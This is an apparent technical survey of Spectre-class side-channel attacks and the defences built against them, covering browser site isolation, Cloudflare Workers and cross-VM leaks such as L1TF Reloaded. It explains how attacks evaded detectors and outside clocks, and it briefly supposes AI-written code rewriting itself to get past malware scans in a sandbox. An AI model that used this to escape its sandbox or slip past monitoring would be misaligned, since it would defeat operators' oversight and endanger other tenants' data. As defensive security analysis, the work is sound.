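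The attack leaked 8 bytes per second. Project Zero's eBPF attack in 2018 had reached about 2,000, roughly 250 times as fast, but the two differ too much in method and hardware for the comparison to measure how well the repairs worked. Even at the lower rate, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), the newer attack took only three to five minutes to extract the hash of the administrator's password, a scrambled form that an attacker can use to check guesses, on Ubuntu 24.04 with its default settings. It could read at most 2,400 bytes in five minutes, so it had to find the hash without copying much of the kernel's memory.

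In its strictest mode, GraalVM masks every memory access by untrusted code to resist Spectre. VUSec found that the mask helps only if the processor enters the code at its normal starting point. They did not obtain any data from GraalVM, but they doubt that the obstacle they met is fundamental.

Antipov (2026), in *Spectre вернулся. Новая атака крадёт секреты через JIT-компиляторы*, reports that the team observed the underlying behaviour on every Intel, AMD and Arm processor it tested, but demonstrated a complete attack only on Intel. Antipov adds that hardware features that restrict where indirect branches may land make such attacks harder but do not remove the mismatch.

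The processor makers told VUSec that their chips already had a way to clear old predictions and that software should use it. Linux's developers added the fix for x86 processors, the family made by Intel and AMD, in early July, almost three months before the public disclosure. The fix skips the clearing step where the kernel already protects the relevant jump with a retpoline, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. At the end of July, Intel engineer Gupta announced in *Backports available* (2026) where Linux distributors could find versions for older kernels. Systems with the update should resist the published attack. But the weakness lay in how JIT compilers and processors interact, and Linux's developers had been strengthening the kernel against Spectre for eight years before fixing this weakness.

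### What the V8 Sandbox is for

V8's developers added the V8 Sandbox inside the process after giving up on software repairs for Spectre, but the sandbox addresses memory corruption, not Spectre. In a keynote abstract from January 2026, V8's Samuel Groß explains that the team chose not to try to verify all of the compiler's optimisations. Instead, the team assumes that some bugs will remain and tries to contain what an attacker can do with them.

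V8's developers count only writes outside the sandbox as violations. Their 2024 document on hardware support for the sandbox gives a practical reason for allowing reads. Sandboxed code regularly needs information stored outside the sandbox, so any hardware they used would have to block writes while allowing reads. They considered memory protection keys, which let a process change its access rights to groups of memory pages, but switching can take more than 100 clock cycles, which is probably too slow for an engine that would switch constantly. They preferred HFI, a proposed processor extension for isolating code within a process. Because preventing reads was not one of the sandbox's goals, they judged protection from Spectre "not necessary" and could choose HFI's faster way of switching, which does not stop speculation.

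The sandbox may still hinder some attacks because it leaves fewer complete memory addresses within an attacker's reach. Cloudflare adopted it partly for that reason after the attack on its Workers platform. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports Cloudflare's warning that the sandbox is not a complete defence, because other variants could still work.

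Proving the compiler correct would also leave side channels open. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine with a JIT compiler whose safety has been verified down to the machine code. The proof rules out memory corruption, which would be a considerable gain over engines in use today, although SafeJIT lacks the optimising stage where most production bugs occur. The proof does not cover side channels or attacks that use speculative execution.

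### Changing the processor

Since the leak comes from the processor, some researchers have proposed changing when it may speculatively read ahead. Okapi, a design by Schmitz and colleagues, controls this by memory page, typically a block of 4 kilobytes. The processor may read ahead into a page only after the program has read that page normally at least once. A Spectre-class attack tries to reach a page that the program could never read normally, so the processor does not read ahead there. The processor clears these permissions when it switches to another thread.

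This slows programs only slightly because they tend to keep returning to the same data. The standard programs that Schmitz and colleagues studied each used about 20 pages on average between switches. After the first read of each page, speculation continues as before. The average slowdown was 3.17%, and the design needed less than 0.4% more circuitry.

Several customers' programs can run in the same thread in a language-level sandbox, so Okapi includes an instruction that clears the permissions on demand. A runtime can use it whenever it switches from one customer's code to another's. This added 1.68% overhead in a WebAssembly runtime. The runtime also has to keep each customer's data on separate memory pages.

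If a host function legitimately reads a page that holds a key, the page becomes open to speculative access, and the runtime must clear that permission afterwards. Schmitz and colleagues offer a special read instruction that never opens the page, but it slows execution further.

These figures are promising compared with the two- to threefold slowdown that V8's developers measured for barriers and retpolines, but they come from a simulated processor and different programs. Okapi also protects only data at rest in memory and the caches, so it does not cover values already in the processor's registers, or older side channels in which a program's normal behaviour reveals its secrets. It requires new processors, so operators cannot install it as an update. Schmitz and colleagues observe that manufacturers have been slow to adopt secure speculation in hardware because earlier designs required large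 changes and ran slowly.

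## How browsers moved the boundary to the operating-system process

When V8's developers gave up on repairing the engine, Chrome needed another way to keep one website's secrets from another. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, last updated in April 2021, assumes that active web content, such as JavaScript and WebAssembly, can read all the data in the process that runs it. If so, no check inside the process can protect a secret from that code, and the browser has to keep the secret out of the process.

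The assumption also implies that defences against ordinary bugs are weaker when they rely on secret values, because Spectre can reveal those values without a bug. The developers extend the warning to any software that runs code from several sources in one address space and tries to keep the sources apart. A language-level sandbox that holds several customers' programs fits this description.

The threat model leaves out attacks that read another process's memory. The developers expect the processor and the operating system to maintain the boundary between processes, because a browser can do nothing if they fail. They also made an exception for Chrome's graphics process, which handles data from every site, because running a separate one for each site would have taken too much time and memory. They did not believe an attacker could control speculative execution there well enough to exploit it,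 but they asked for any evidence to the contrary.

### Two kinds of attacker

Chrome used several processes for about ten years before it separated websites from one another. Renderer processes, which have few privileges, run and draw web pages, while a more privileged browser process manages stored passwords, cookies and other resources. This arrangement protected the user's computer from web pages, but not the pages from each other. A malicious page could embed a bank's page in a frame, and both would run in the same renderer.

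*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome's team moved the boundary to the operating-system process. The team planned for two kinds of attacker. A memory disclosure attacker, such as one using Spectre, can read everything in the renderer but can't run arbitrary code there or send forged messages to the browser process. A renderer exploit attacker has found a software bug and may control the whole renderer, so it can also claim to be another site and ask the browser process for that site's cookies. This second attacker has escaped the language-level sandbox, but the operating system still restricts what the renderer can do.

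Reis and colleagues consider the first attacker less powerful but more persistent, because browser developers cannot fix a processor's speculation the way they can fix a bug in their own code.

### How site isolation works

Site isolation keeps pages from different sites in different processes. Chrome defines a site as the scheme (such as HTTPS) plus the registered domain. This is broader than the origin, the unit used in the web's security rules, which consists of the scheme, the full host name and the port number. If a company runs its mail service and its shop on two subdomains, they have different origins but belong to one site, so they can share a process.

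Chrome's team chose the broader unit because of an old web feature, document.domain, which lets pages on two subdomains access each other directly if both opt in. Reis and colleagues found that using origins instead could break up to 13.4% of page loads. In a Chromium video, Reis explains that the browser cannot determine in advance whether two pages will use the feature, and cannot move one of them to another process later.

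The browser process works out a page's site from its address and locks a renderer to that site. When the user follows a link to another site, the browser process replaces the renderer. It also keeps the tab's history, which can include half-completed forms, and gives each renderer only the entries for its own site.

Frames were the hardest part because Chrome's rendering engine relied on direct access to every frame on a page. Under site isolation, a page with three documents from one site and one from another needs two renderers, and each holds a placeholder for any frame that runs in the other. If a script sends a message to such a frame, the placeholder passes it to the browser process, which forwards it to the right renderer.

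Many ordinary features needed similar changes. To search a page for a word, the browser process now collects results from each renderer, and it must not reveal to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame. A separate process combines the frames into one picture so that one site cannot read what another site's frame displays. Renderers must also share some information, such as the names of frames. WebKit is building a similar design for Safari, and its *Site Isolation* warns against sharing anything sensitive in this way, since a speculative attack could read it in any of the processes.

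Separating the pages is not enough, because any page can request images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request a private bank document as if it were an image. The document would fail to display, but it would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore uses Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB) to filter responses before they reach the renderer. CORB blocks HTML, XML and JSON, the formats that most often carry private data, unless the other site has given permission.

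Servers often mislabel files, so CORB also inspects the beginning of a response to confirm its type. If it cannot confirm the type, it usually lets the response through. Reis and colleagues found that CORB blocked less than 1% of responses, whereas a filter that relied on labels alone would have blocked 20% and broken many websites. Avoiding this breakage leaves CORB's protection incomplete. It does not cover images, video, scripts or style sheets, and it misses some mislabeled private files.

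These measures are enough against an attacker who can only read memory. To stop an attacker who controls the renderer, the browser process must also check every request against the site to which it has locked that renderer, and refuse requests for another site's cookies, stored passwords or permissions. An uncompromised renderer makes the same checks and never sends such requests, so the browser process can treat one as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, desktop Chrome has defended against Spectre since version 67 and against fully compromised renderers since version 77.

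Even a correctly locked process can receive too much data. Chromium's developers want the browser to get the user's consent before it copies a password or card number into a renderer. The user should give that consent by clicking on the browser's own interface, because a compromised page can forge a click on itself.

### A five-year project, and what it cost

Chrome's team began site isolation before Spectre was disclosed, to defend against bugs in the renderer. Reis and colleagues describe a five-year effort in which around 350 people added or changed about 450,000 lines of code. The team first separated web pages from browser extensions, then let companies isolate selected sites. Spectre made the rest of the work urgent. In July 2018, Reis announced that Chrome 67 had turned on site isolation for 99% of desktop users and that the team was holding back the other 1% to monitor performance.

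The team measured the costs over two weeks in October 2018, comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without site isolation.

| Measure | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
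| Share of page changes that switch process | 5.73% | 56.0% |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9% to 13%, much less than the number of processes did, because the same work was spread over smaller renderers. Chrome also lets frames from the same site share a process across tabs, and it keeps a spare process ready so that new pages can load without waiting for one to start. Returning to an earlier page slowed down the most because the browser often has that page stored, so there is no network delay to hide the time needed to start a process.

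Individual pages can differ greatly from these averages. When Reis and colleagues loaded single pages with nothing else open, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory. A platform that runs many small programs, each from a different customer, may be more like that page than like an ordinary browsing session, where several tabs often come from the same site.

Site isolation also let Chrome's team remove the compiler's Spectre defences, which had slowed some programs by up to 15%, and restore precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer. The recovered speed and features partly offset the extra memory that separate processes use.

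There is less direct evidence on security than on speed. Reis and colleagues compared the design with published types of speculative attack and concluded that it addresses every relevant one that stays inside a process. This is true almost by definition if the secrets are in another process. They also found that Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after, both of which site isolation blocked. The numbers are small, but the team had found 94 similar bugs reported from 2014 to 2018, so the design had value even without Spectre.

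The new boundary also has bugs. One flaw in how Chrome assigned pages to processes let an attacker share a victim site's renderer, and the team fixed it. Oskov told PortSwigger that the team had also closed bypasses in features including payments and network connections (*Confining untrustworthy code*). These are ordinary mistakes that a browser update can fix, unlike a leak in the processor.

Phones have less memory, so Chrome for Android isolates only some sites. Since Chrome 77, on devices with at least 2 GB of memory, it has isolated the sites that users log into, which increases memory use by 3% to 5%. Chrome 92 extended this to sites where users log in through another company's account. Devices with less memory get no site isolation. WebView, the component that Android apps use to show web pages, has none either. It runs web content in a separate process from the app, but puts all websites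 in that one process.

### Cross-origin isolation

An isolated page can still contain data from other sites, because browsers allow it to include their images and scripts. Restoring a precise clock to every page would make that data easier to steal. Chromium's developers therefore decided to offer features such as SharedArrayBuffer only to pages that accept tighter limits on what enters their process.

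A page opts in by sending two instructions to the browser. Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy cuts the page's links to windows from other origins, so the browser can run the page in a separate process from those windows. Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy makes the browser load material from other origins only if its owners have agreed. A page with both protections is called cross-origin isolated. An attack from such a page should reach only the page's own data and material whose owners have accepted the risk.

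This reverses the policy of early 2018, when browsers made clocks less precise for everyone but left valuable data in shared processes. Chrome supported both instructions from version 83, and its developers planned to require them before a page could use SharedArrayBuffer. Attackers can still use coarser clocks, but the rules keep the most convenient clock out of processes that hold other people's data. Website owners have to test whether their embedded videos, advertisements and login windows still work under the rules.

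### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla reached the same conclusion as Google. As it began rolling out process separation in Firefox, The Hacker News (2021) quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, who called separation by the operating system "the only way" to get the memory protection needed against Spectre-like attacks. Desktop users received it first, and Firefox for Android gained the same safeguards in version 147 on 13 January 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026).

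Apple's Safari has been slower to adopt site isolation. It runs web content in separate processes, but without site isolation a frame from another site loads in the same process as the page around it. WebKit's developers planned to move each site's frames into their own process, then repair the features this breaks, and then recover the lost speed. In January 2025 they were still on the second step. The following month, Wilander (2025) opened a public record of the work, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, and noted that Apple had been tracking it internally for quite some time.

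WebKit's work on site isolation was well advanced by mid-2026 but not finished. Liu (2026) updated WebKit's testing tools to run the engine as if site isolation were the default, which suggests that it was not. A change by Suzuki (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active* also treats it as a setting that can be on or off. Apple's notes for a November 2026 preview of Safari, which appear on WebKit's news page alongside a report by Igalia (2026), describe a new warning for web developers whose pages expect cross-origin isolation but do not get it. Safari users had therefore gone more than eight years after Spectre's disclosure without the default protection that Chrome's desktop users received within seven months.

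Apple's delay also affected people who used other browsers on iPhones and iPads, because Apple required all of those browsers to use WebKit. Chrome on an iPhone therefore could not use Chrome's own site isolation. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns against this rule, argues that Apple fell several years behind on an important protection and kept competitors from providing it.

### Spook.js and pages that share a site

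Chromium's developers knew that using sites as the boundary would leave some pages exposed to others on the same site. Their threat model gives the example of a hostile, poorly maintained subdomain that could share a process with a company's main website. In September 2021 academic researchers published Spook.js, an attack that exploited this weakness. On a blogging service that gave users their own subdomains, a malicious blog could read data from other pages of the service that the visitor had open, including a password that the browser had filled in automatically. Site isolation was working as designed, but it treated the malicious blog and the other pages as parts of the same site.

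The researchers also used a malicious browser extension to read data from a password manager. Chrome had let extensions from different developers share processes to save memory. Google responded by isolating all extensions from one another in Chrome 92.

Website owners can avoid the first problem by hosting users' code and login pages on different registered domains. Chrome also lets administrators list origins that should have their own processes. An experimental mode isolates every origin, but it breaks pages that rely on document.domain and increases the number of processes. In June 2026, Chromium's process documentation still described the site as the typical process boundary.

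Any operator who groups sandboxed programs by owner faces the same choice. A company's AI agents may all belong to one account and still handle data from people who should not see each other's files. If the operator puts those agents in one process because they share an account, the process boundary does not separate those people's data.

### iLeakage

Two years after Spook.js, researchers demonstrated iLeakage against Safari. According to Ruhr University Bochum, they got around Safari's separation of pages by making a second web page open in the attacker's process. They could then recover the contents of a Gmail inbox or a password filled in by a password manager, according to The Hacker News (2023). All browsers on iPhones and iPads were exposed because they used WebKit, but Chrome and Firefox on Macs were not.

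Safari's coarse clock did not stop the attack. According to *iLeakage* on Michael Tsai's blog, one version used a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, so the attacker did not need to measure how long either one took. This weakens the case for relying on clock restrictions, because a program with no clock to read may still be able to tell which of two events happened first.

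The researchers called iLeakage "a significantly difficult attack to orchestrate end-to-end", according to Dark Reading's *Safari Side-Channel Attack Enables Browser Theft*. It required detailed knowledge of both side channels and Safari. They told Apple about the attack on 12 September 2022. When they published in October 2023, Apple had added a defence to Safari on Macs but left it off by default.

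### SLAP and FLOP

In January 2025 a group that included three of the iLeakage researchers described two further weaknesses in Apple's processors, SLAP and FLOP. In SLAP, the processor guesses which memory address the program will read next. In FLOP, it guesses the value that a read will return and continues working with the guess. A wrong guess can lead it past the checks that protect memory. In *SLAP*, Kim, Genkin and Yarom write that new variants have kept appearing since 2018 because speculative attacks are hard to stop completely in hardware.

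The researchers used SLAP to recover private emails from Safari, according to AppleInsider. They demonstrated FLOP on both Safari and Chrome, recovering data that included location history, calendar events and credit card details, according to their summary in Semiconductor Engineering. Chrome's site isolation limits what an attacker can find after the processor guesses wrong, though it doesn't prevent the wrong guess, because the attacking page shares its process only with pages from its own site. AppleInsider found no evidence that criminals had used either attack.

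| Attack | Browser affected | Why the victim's data was within reach | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spook.js, 2021 | Chrome | Pages from one site, or several extensions, shared a process | Google separated extensions from one another |
| iLeakage, 2023 | Safari, and all browsers on iPhones and iPads | The attacker could bring another site's page into its process | Apple added a defence on Macs, off by default |
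| SLAP, 2025 | Safari | Safari lacked full site isolation | Apple planned a security update |
| FLOP, 2025 | Safari and Chrome | A wrong guess about data bypassed memory checks within the process | Apple planned a security update |

MacRumors' *Apple to Patch Web Browser Vulnerabilities Affecting Recent Macs, iPads and iPhones* (2025) reports that the researchers told Apple about SLAP in May 2024 and FLOP that September. The affected devices included Mac laptops from 2022 onwards and iPhones and iPads from 2021 onwards. Apple had not patched either flaw when the researchers went public, but it told them a fix would come in a later security update and said it saw no immediate risk to users.

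Hector Martin, a developer known for bringing Linux to Apple's computers, argues that the processors are working as designed and that browser makers already have the means to prevent both attacks. In comments reproduced in Michael Tsai's blog post *SLAP and FLOP Side-Channel Attacks*, he points to two documented processor settings, one that prevents SLAP and one that prevents FLOP. If he is right, browsers could turn off these predictions while running code from websites, probably with some loss of speed. But each setting controls only a kind of prediction that the processor's designers already know about. Keeping other sites' data out of the process also limits the damage from predictions that researchers have yet to discover.

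## Cloud platforms that run many customers' code in one process

A separate process for each site suits a browser because a browser runs few programs at once. A cloud platform may have to keep thousands of customers' programs ready on one machine, and many of them run for less than a millisecond at a time. Cloudflare, which runs servers in hundreds of locations, decided that a process for each program was impractical. On its Workers platform, each customer's program (a "Worker") runs in a V8 isolate, and thousands of isolates share a process.

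### The case for sharing a process

An isolate starts quickly because the platform doesn't have to start a process for it. Cloudflare's *Cloud Computing without Containers* (2018) gives the start-up time as 5 milliseconds, and says that switching a processor from one process to another can take as much as 100 microseconds. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta, 2026) puts an isolate's start-up time at a few milliseconds and its memory use at a few megabytes, compared with hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes for a typical container.

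Memory is especially scarce on Workers because Cloudflare runs every customer's code in every location, including some with room for only a few machines. According to Cloudflare's *Security model* page, each machine must therefore hold thousands of active customers, which leaves each a couple of megabytes. Giving every customer a separate process could also multiply processor time by ten. Cloudflare says it would then have to limit the service to a small number of large companies.

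Some platforms use WebAssembly instead of or alongside JavaScript. Developers can compile many languages to WebAssembly, including Rust and Python, and the host still controls how the code becomes machine instructions. Compilers such as Swivel can add protection against Spectre, though the slowdown varies from program to program. Akamai, another large network company, sells a WebAssembly sandbox for AI agents and the code they write. Workers also accepts WebAssembly, but Varda and colleagues recommend JavaScript for short pieces of code because it loads and runs much faster there.

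The low overhead of isolates can also improve security, because an operator can give every task a new isolate and then discard it. Containers start more slowly, so operators may keep them running and reuse them for different tasks, which risks exposing one task's data to the next. Reusing the hardware beneath containers can also expose data, even on a platform that separates the containers carefully. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that outside researchers had found a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads.

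A platform that doesn't accept precompiled machine code has more control over what programs can do. Software written for an ordinary operating system needs precise clocks and threads, and browsers cannot easily remove features that websites already use. Cloudflare left precise clocks and threads out of Workers from the start. It also runs the servers itself, so it can install V8's security fixes in under 24 hours. Google had reported a delay of 15 days for Chrome, down from 33.

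Cloudflare also argues that no boundary fully stops Spectre while customers share hardware, even if each customer has its own virtual machine. That is true, but the Spectre defences in operating systems and hypervisors do not separate isolates within a process, so Cloudflare has to supply its own defences.

### Cloudflare's defences

The first defence is to stop a Worker from timing its own code. A Worker's clock shows the time of its last input or output and does not advance while code runs. Workers also have no shared memory or multiple threads, which a program could use to build its own clock.

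A Worker can still get the time from a clock elsewhere, so Cloudflare also limits what an attack could reach. It sorts customers by trust into separate copies of the runtime, called cordons. A customer on the free plan, for example, never shares a process with a large corporate customer. Each process can reach files and the network only through helper processes, which restrict its requests. A Worker that read the whole process could find other customers' code and data, including passwords and access keys stored with their Workers, but not the keys for encrypted web traffic, which Cloudflare keeps outside the process.

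Other measures slow an attack. Cloudflare restarts the runtime daily, which changes the memory layout and forces an attacker to search again. It also moves suspicious Workers into separate processes. Its developers reason that slowing an attack makes it practical to slow it further, because an attack that takes hours leaves time to detect the program and move it.

They compare this with encryption, which anyone could break by guessing for long enough. The comparison is imperfect because the time needed to guess a key depends on the known number of possible keys, whereas a side-channel attack could become faster if someone finds a better technique.

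### The 2021 study with TU Graz

Cloudflare tested its defences with researchers from Graz University of Technology, some of whom had helped discover Spectre. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) describes their attack on a local copy of Workers. The sandbox offered no usable clock, so the researchers used a separate timing server. The attack leaked 120 bits per hour.

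This was an estimate of the best an attacker could do with that method. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) explains that the timing server was on the same machine, which had no other work to do. The team assumed that the attacker knew where the secret was and that every attempt succeeded, and they left V8's masking off to speed up development. The attack did not work under the default running-time limit of 50 milliseconds. However, the researchers warned that slow demonstrations often need only more engineering to become practical, and Cloudflare said it was not comfortable relying on the attack's slowness.

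The team therefore developed dynamic process isolation, which gives a separate process only to programs that look suspicious. Processors can count events such as branches and cache misses. A Spectre-class attack repeats a short piece of code many times, so it runs far more branches than an ordinary Worker relative to the amount of code it uses. If this ratio passes a threshold, the system moves the Worker to its own process, where it keeps running. Some false alarms are acceptable because they slow the Worker somewhat but do not interrupt the customer's service.

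On Cloudflare's production machines, the detector falsely flagged 0.61% of Workers. The strictest threshold the team reported would have flagged 21%. Detection added 2% overhead. The team had also tried recording individual mispredicted branches, but this slowed the production system by 50%.

Isolating every Worker would have used much more processor time and memory. In a test with typical light Workers, separate processes used eight times the processor time and two to five times the memory. For one unusually demanding Worker, processor time rose by about 60% and memory by 20% to 70%. If all Workers did the same amount of work, isolating 0.61% of them at eight times the processor time would raise the total by about 4%, while isolating all of them would raise it by 700%.

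The detector caught the team's own attack, 13 standard examples of Spectre, 100 computer-generated variants and Google's 2021 browser demonstration. The researchers found an attacker could stay below the threshold by leaking only about 1 bit per hour, and proposed a limit on requests to block that too. They could not measure how many real attacks the detector missed, because they assumed nobody was attacking the production system. They still concluded that the method fully mitigated Spectre attacks between customers. The peer-reviewed version, *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud* (2022), repeated that conclusion.

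### How long a secret would take to leak

At 120 bits per hour, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 2.1 hours, and a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) would take about 66,700 hours. The table gives the same calculation for other published rates. All of these figures assume a steady, error-free leak from a known location.

| Measurement | Leak rate | 256-bit key | One-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
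| Google's browser demonstration, 2021 | 1 kB/s | 32 milliseconds | 17 minutes |
| The same with a millisecond clock, measured by Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues | 9.46 B/s | 3.4 seconds | 29 hours |
| Workers, local copy, 2021 | 120 bits per hour | 2 hours 8 minutes | 7.6 years |
| Workers, in production, published 2026 | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 7.7 days |

At the 2021 rate for Workers, short lifetimes protect even small secrets. If a key expires after an hour, the attacker will have read less than half of it. A daily restart limits the attacker to 2,880 bits before everything moves in memory, and the attacker must use some of those to find the secret. Cloudflare expected that search to require reading hundreds or thousands of other bits, and reading a thousand would take more than eight hours.

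The estimate no longer held once Cloudflare researchers and a team from the University of Edinburgh found a faster attack. In work from 2024 and early 2025, they leaked data 360 times as fast as in 2021. At that rate, an attacker can read a thousand bits during the search in 83 seconds, so a key that lasts an hour has almost no protection. If the process restarts once a day, the attacker can leak about 130 kilobytes between restarts, which is the size of some 4,000 keys but only a fraction of the one-megabyte file.

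The 2026 figures are also somewhat favourable to the attacker. The researchers ran the tests at night, when the machine was fairly quiet, and a busier machine slowed the attack. At the reported accuracy of 99.16%, one reading of a 256-bit key would contain about two wrong bits. Allowing for this might turn 21 seconds into several minutes, but it would not restore the 2021 margin. Operators who base a key's lifetime on the fastest published leak need to allow for a much faster one.

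### What Cloudflare changed after the faster attack

Schwarzl and colleagues carried out the faster attack on the live Workers platform, using only programs they controlled, and read a login token from a neighbouring Worker. Cloudflare reports no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years (Schwarzl and Pedersen, *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, 2026). But its *Security model* page is now out of date in stating that testers could not develop a remote timing attack that works in production.

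Dynamic process isolation missed the attack for two reasons. It isolated a suspicious Worker only at the end of a run, and some Workers could keep one run going for more than 20 hours. Heavy network traffic also lowered the ratio the detector measured, so the attack looked like an ordinary program that communicates a lot. Cloudflare has since improved the detector's handling of both cases. Schwarzl and colleagues consider the problem fundamental to this kind of detection, because an attacker controls how much its program communicates.

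They also found no way to stop a program from using an outside clock if it is allowed to contact other machines. Even a clock more than 1,200 kilometres away was precise to hundreds of microseconds.

Cloudflare therefore added a hardware boundary inside the process. With memory protection keys, the processor labels each region of memory with a key and lets each thread use only the regions whose keys it holds. *Safe in the sandbox* (Corry and Gupta, 2025) describes how Cloudflare gave each isolate's memory a random key. Current processors offer up to 15 keys and V8 needs a few of them, which leaves about 12. If a Worker tries to read another Worker's memory, there is an 11 in 12 (92%) chance that their keys differ and the processor blocks the read.

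The TU Graz study had dismissed the keys as impractical because a process held thousands of Workers. The time needed to switch keys, which had worried V8's developers, matters less if the runtime switches only when it moves from one customer to another. If each switch took 100 cycles, 10,000 switches per second would use less than a thousandth of a modern processor core's time.

Cloudflare then improved on random assignment by placing the isolates' memory areas side by side and assigning the keys in rotation, so that no two areas within 32 gibibytes of each other have the same key. An attacker who corrupts the recorded length of an array can reach at most that far, so any other isolate's memory within reach has a different key.

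A Spectre-class attack that can read any address does not have this limit. There are also only 12 keys, so many isolates in a large process must share one. Cloudflare relies on the V8 Sandbox to make such reads harder, but Schwarzl and colleagues note that some objects still contain full memory addresses. An attacker who can run arbitrary machine code could also turn off the keys' protection. Schwarzl and Pedersen therefore describe the keys as a way to reduce leakage, not as a complete defense against Spectre.

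Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that hardware-assisted protection is the most effective defence for a shared process, and that Cloudflare's earlier software measures were insufficient. Cloudflare's platform, the leading example of a language-level sandbox in the cloud, no longer relies on the language alone to keep customers' data apart.

### Isolates for AI-written code

Cloudflare opened Dynamic Workers, a feature for running AI-written code, for public testing on 24 March 2026, according to *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing*. The feature lets one Worker create another from code supplied at runtime, run it and then discard it. Zite, a company whose customers build applications by chatting with an AI system, reports using the feature for millions of requests a day.

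Cloudflare's argument is partly economic. Its *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) estimates that giving every US knowledge worker an AI assistant would require about 24 million simultaneous sessions, or 500,000 to a million server processors at 25 to 50 users per processor. Cloudflare sells the cheaper alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also accepts that coding agents still need containers, because they use a file system, command-line tools and arbitrary compiled programs.

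Isolates' advantage over containers in startup speed is shrinking. Cloudflare (2026) announced in September that its containers started six times faster than before. If the earlier claim that isolates start a hundred times faster referred to the older containers, isolates would now start about 17 times faster. Their lower memory use remains a separate reason to prefer them.

Companies are also using these sandboxes for larger AI-built applications. InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) describes an open-source platform where teams build software for their own work. Under the platform's capability-based security model, a program can use only the resources it is given.

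Varda and colleagues acknowledge that V8 has more security bugs than typical hypervisors and is harder to secure than a virtual machine. They add other defenses, including fast updates, cordons, memory protection keys and scans for malicious code. Scanning for known patterns probably helps least against an AI system that can rewrite its program after each rejection.

An operator can completely block a Dynamic Worker's internet access, which removes the most direct route to an outside clock. Functions the operator provides might still help code in the Worker measure time. The operator can also keep passwords and access keys out of AI-written code by adding them to the code's requests as those requests leave the sandbox. Varda and colleagues say the agent therefore cannot leak these credentials.

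That is true of ordinary access, but a Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same machine as the Worker that created it, and sometimes on the same thread. If the parent Worker has the credentials in memory, they may be in the same process as the AI-written code, where a Spectre-class attack that got past the other defences could read them. LeakLess, a research design that Schwarzl and colleagues discuss, avoids this by keeping secrets in a separate process or on another machine. But developers have to mark which data is secret, and a Worker sometimes needs to process the secret itself.

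## What still leaks between processes and between virtual machines

Moving a secret into another process protects it only if the processor keeps processes isolated from each other. Chromium's threat model assumes that it does, but since 2018 researchers have repeatedly found processors that don't. Virtual machines on the same host have the same problem.

### What neighbours share

Processes and virtual machines have their own memory addresses but share a chip. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes hardware that keeps traces of past activity, such as caches and branch predictors, from hardware that keeps none, such as the connections between cores and memory. Programs still compete for the capacity of those connections.

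Programs that take turns on one core can find traces of each other in that core's private caches and predictors. Programs on different cores share the largest cache, the memory chips and the connections to them. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls hyperthreading, lets a core run two programs at once. Each program has its own hardware thread, but they share most of the core's parts. Workloads on the same machine often share storage too, which is how the flaw in Cloudflare's container service could expose data from earlier workloads.

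Some leaks are flaws: the processor briefly works with data that a program isn't allowed to read, or lets one program influence another's speculative execution. Processor makers and operating-system developers can usually fix these once they know about them. Ordinary timing channels are harder to remove because the hardware is working as designed, and a program learns about another program only from how fast its own code runs.

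### L1TF and its return in 2025

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), discovered in January 2018, affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. Every memory address a virtual machine uses goes through two translations. The guest's kernel controls the first, and the hypervisor controls the second, which confines the guest to its own memory. On the affected processors, an address that fails the first translation can skip the second. The processor then speculatively uses whatever the core's L1 data cache holds for that address. A guest can therefore read any data on the host while it is in that cache.

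Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues explain in *Rain* that stopping L1TF completely requires a newer processor or turning off hardware support for the second translation. Turning it off slows machines too much for cloud providers, so they try to keep other customers' data out of the cache. They empty the cache before a guest runs and use core scheduling, which lets two programs share a core at the same time only if each is trusted not to attack the other. Similar precautions apply to MDS, a family of flaws published in 2019 that leak data from inside an Intel core.

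Even with these measures, the hypervisor may run on one hardware thread while a guest runs on the other, and the hypervisor's data then passes through the cache they share. Linux's developers doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice, but in 2025 Hertogh and colleagues did so with an attack they named L1TF Reloaded. They found a bounds check in the hypervisor that the processor could mispredict, causing the processor to load data of the attacker's choice into the cache. This is only half of a Spectre attack because it doesn't reveal the data, so they used L1TF to read it from the cache.

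The researchers rented ordinary virtual machines from Google and Amazon, with both companies' permission, and attacked only their own. On Google's cloud, one virtual machine extracted a web server's private key from another in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. The attack still worked when the team added heavy cache, disk and network activity, succeeding in all ten further runs in an average of 15.2 hours. Neither company's monitoring detected the experiments over several months.

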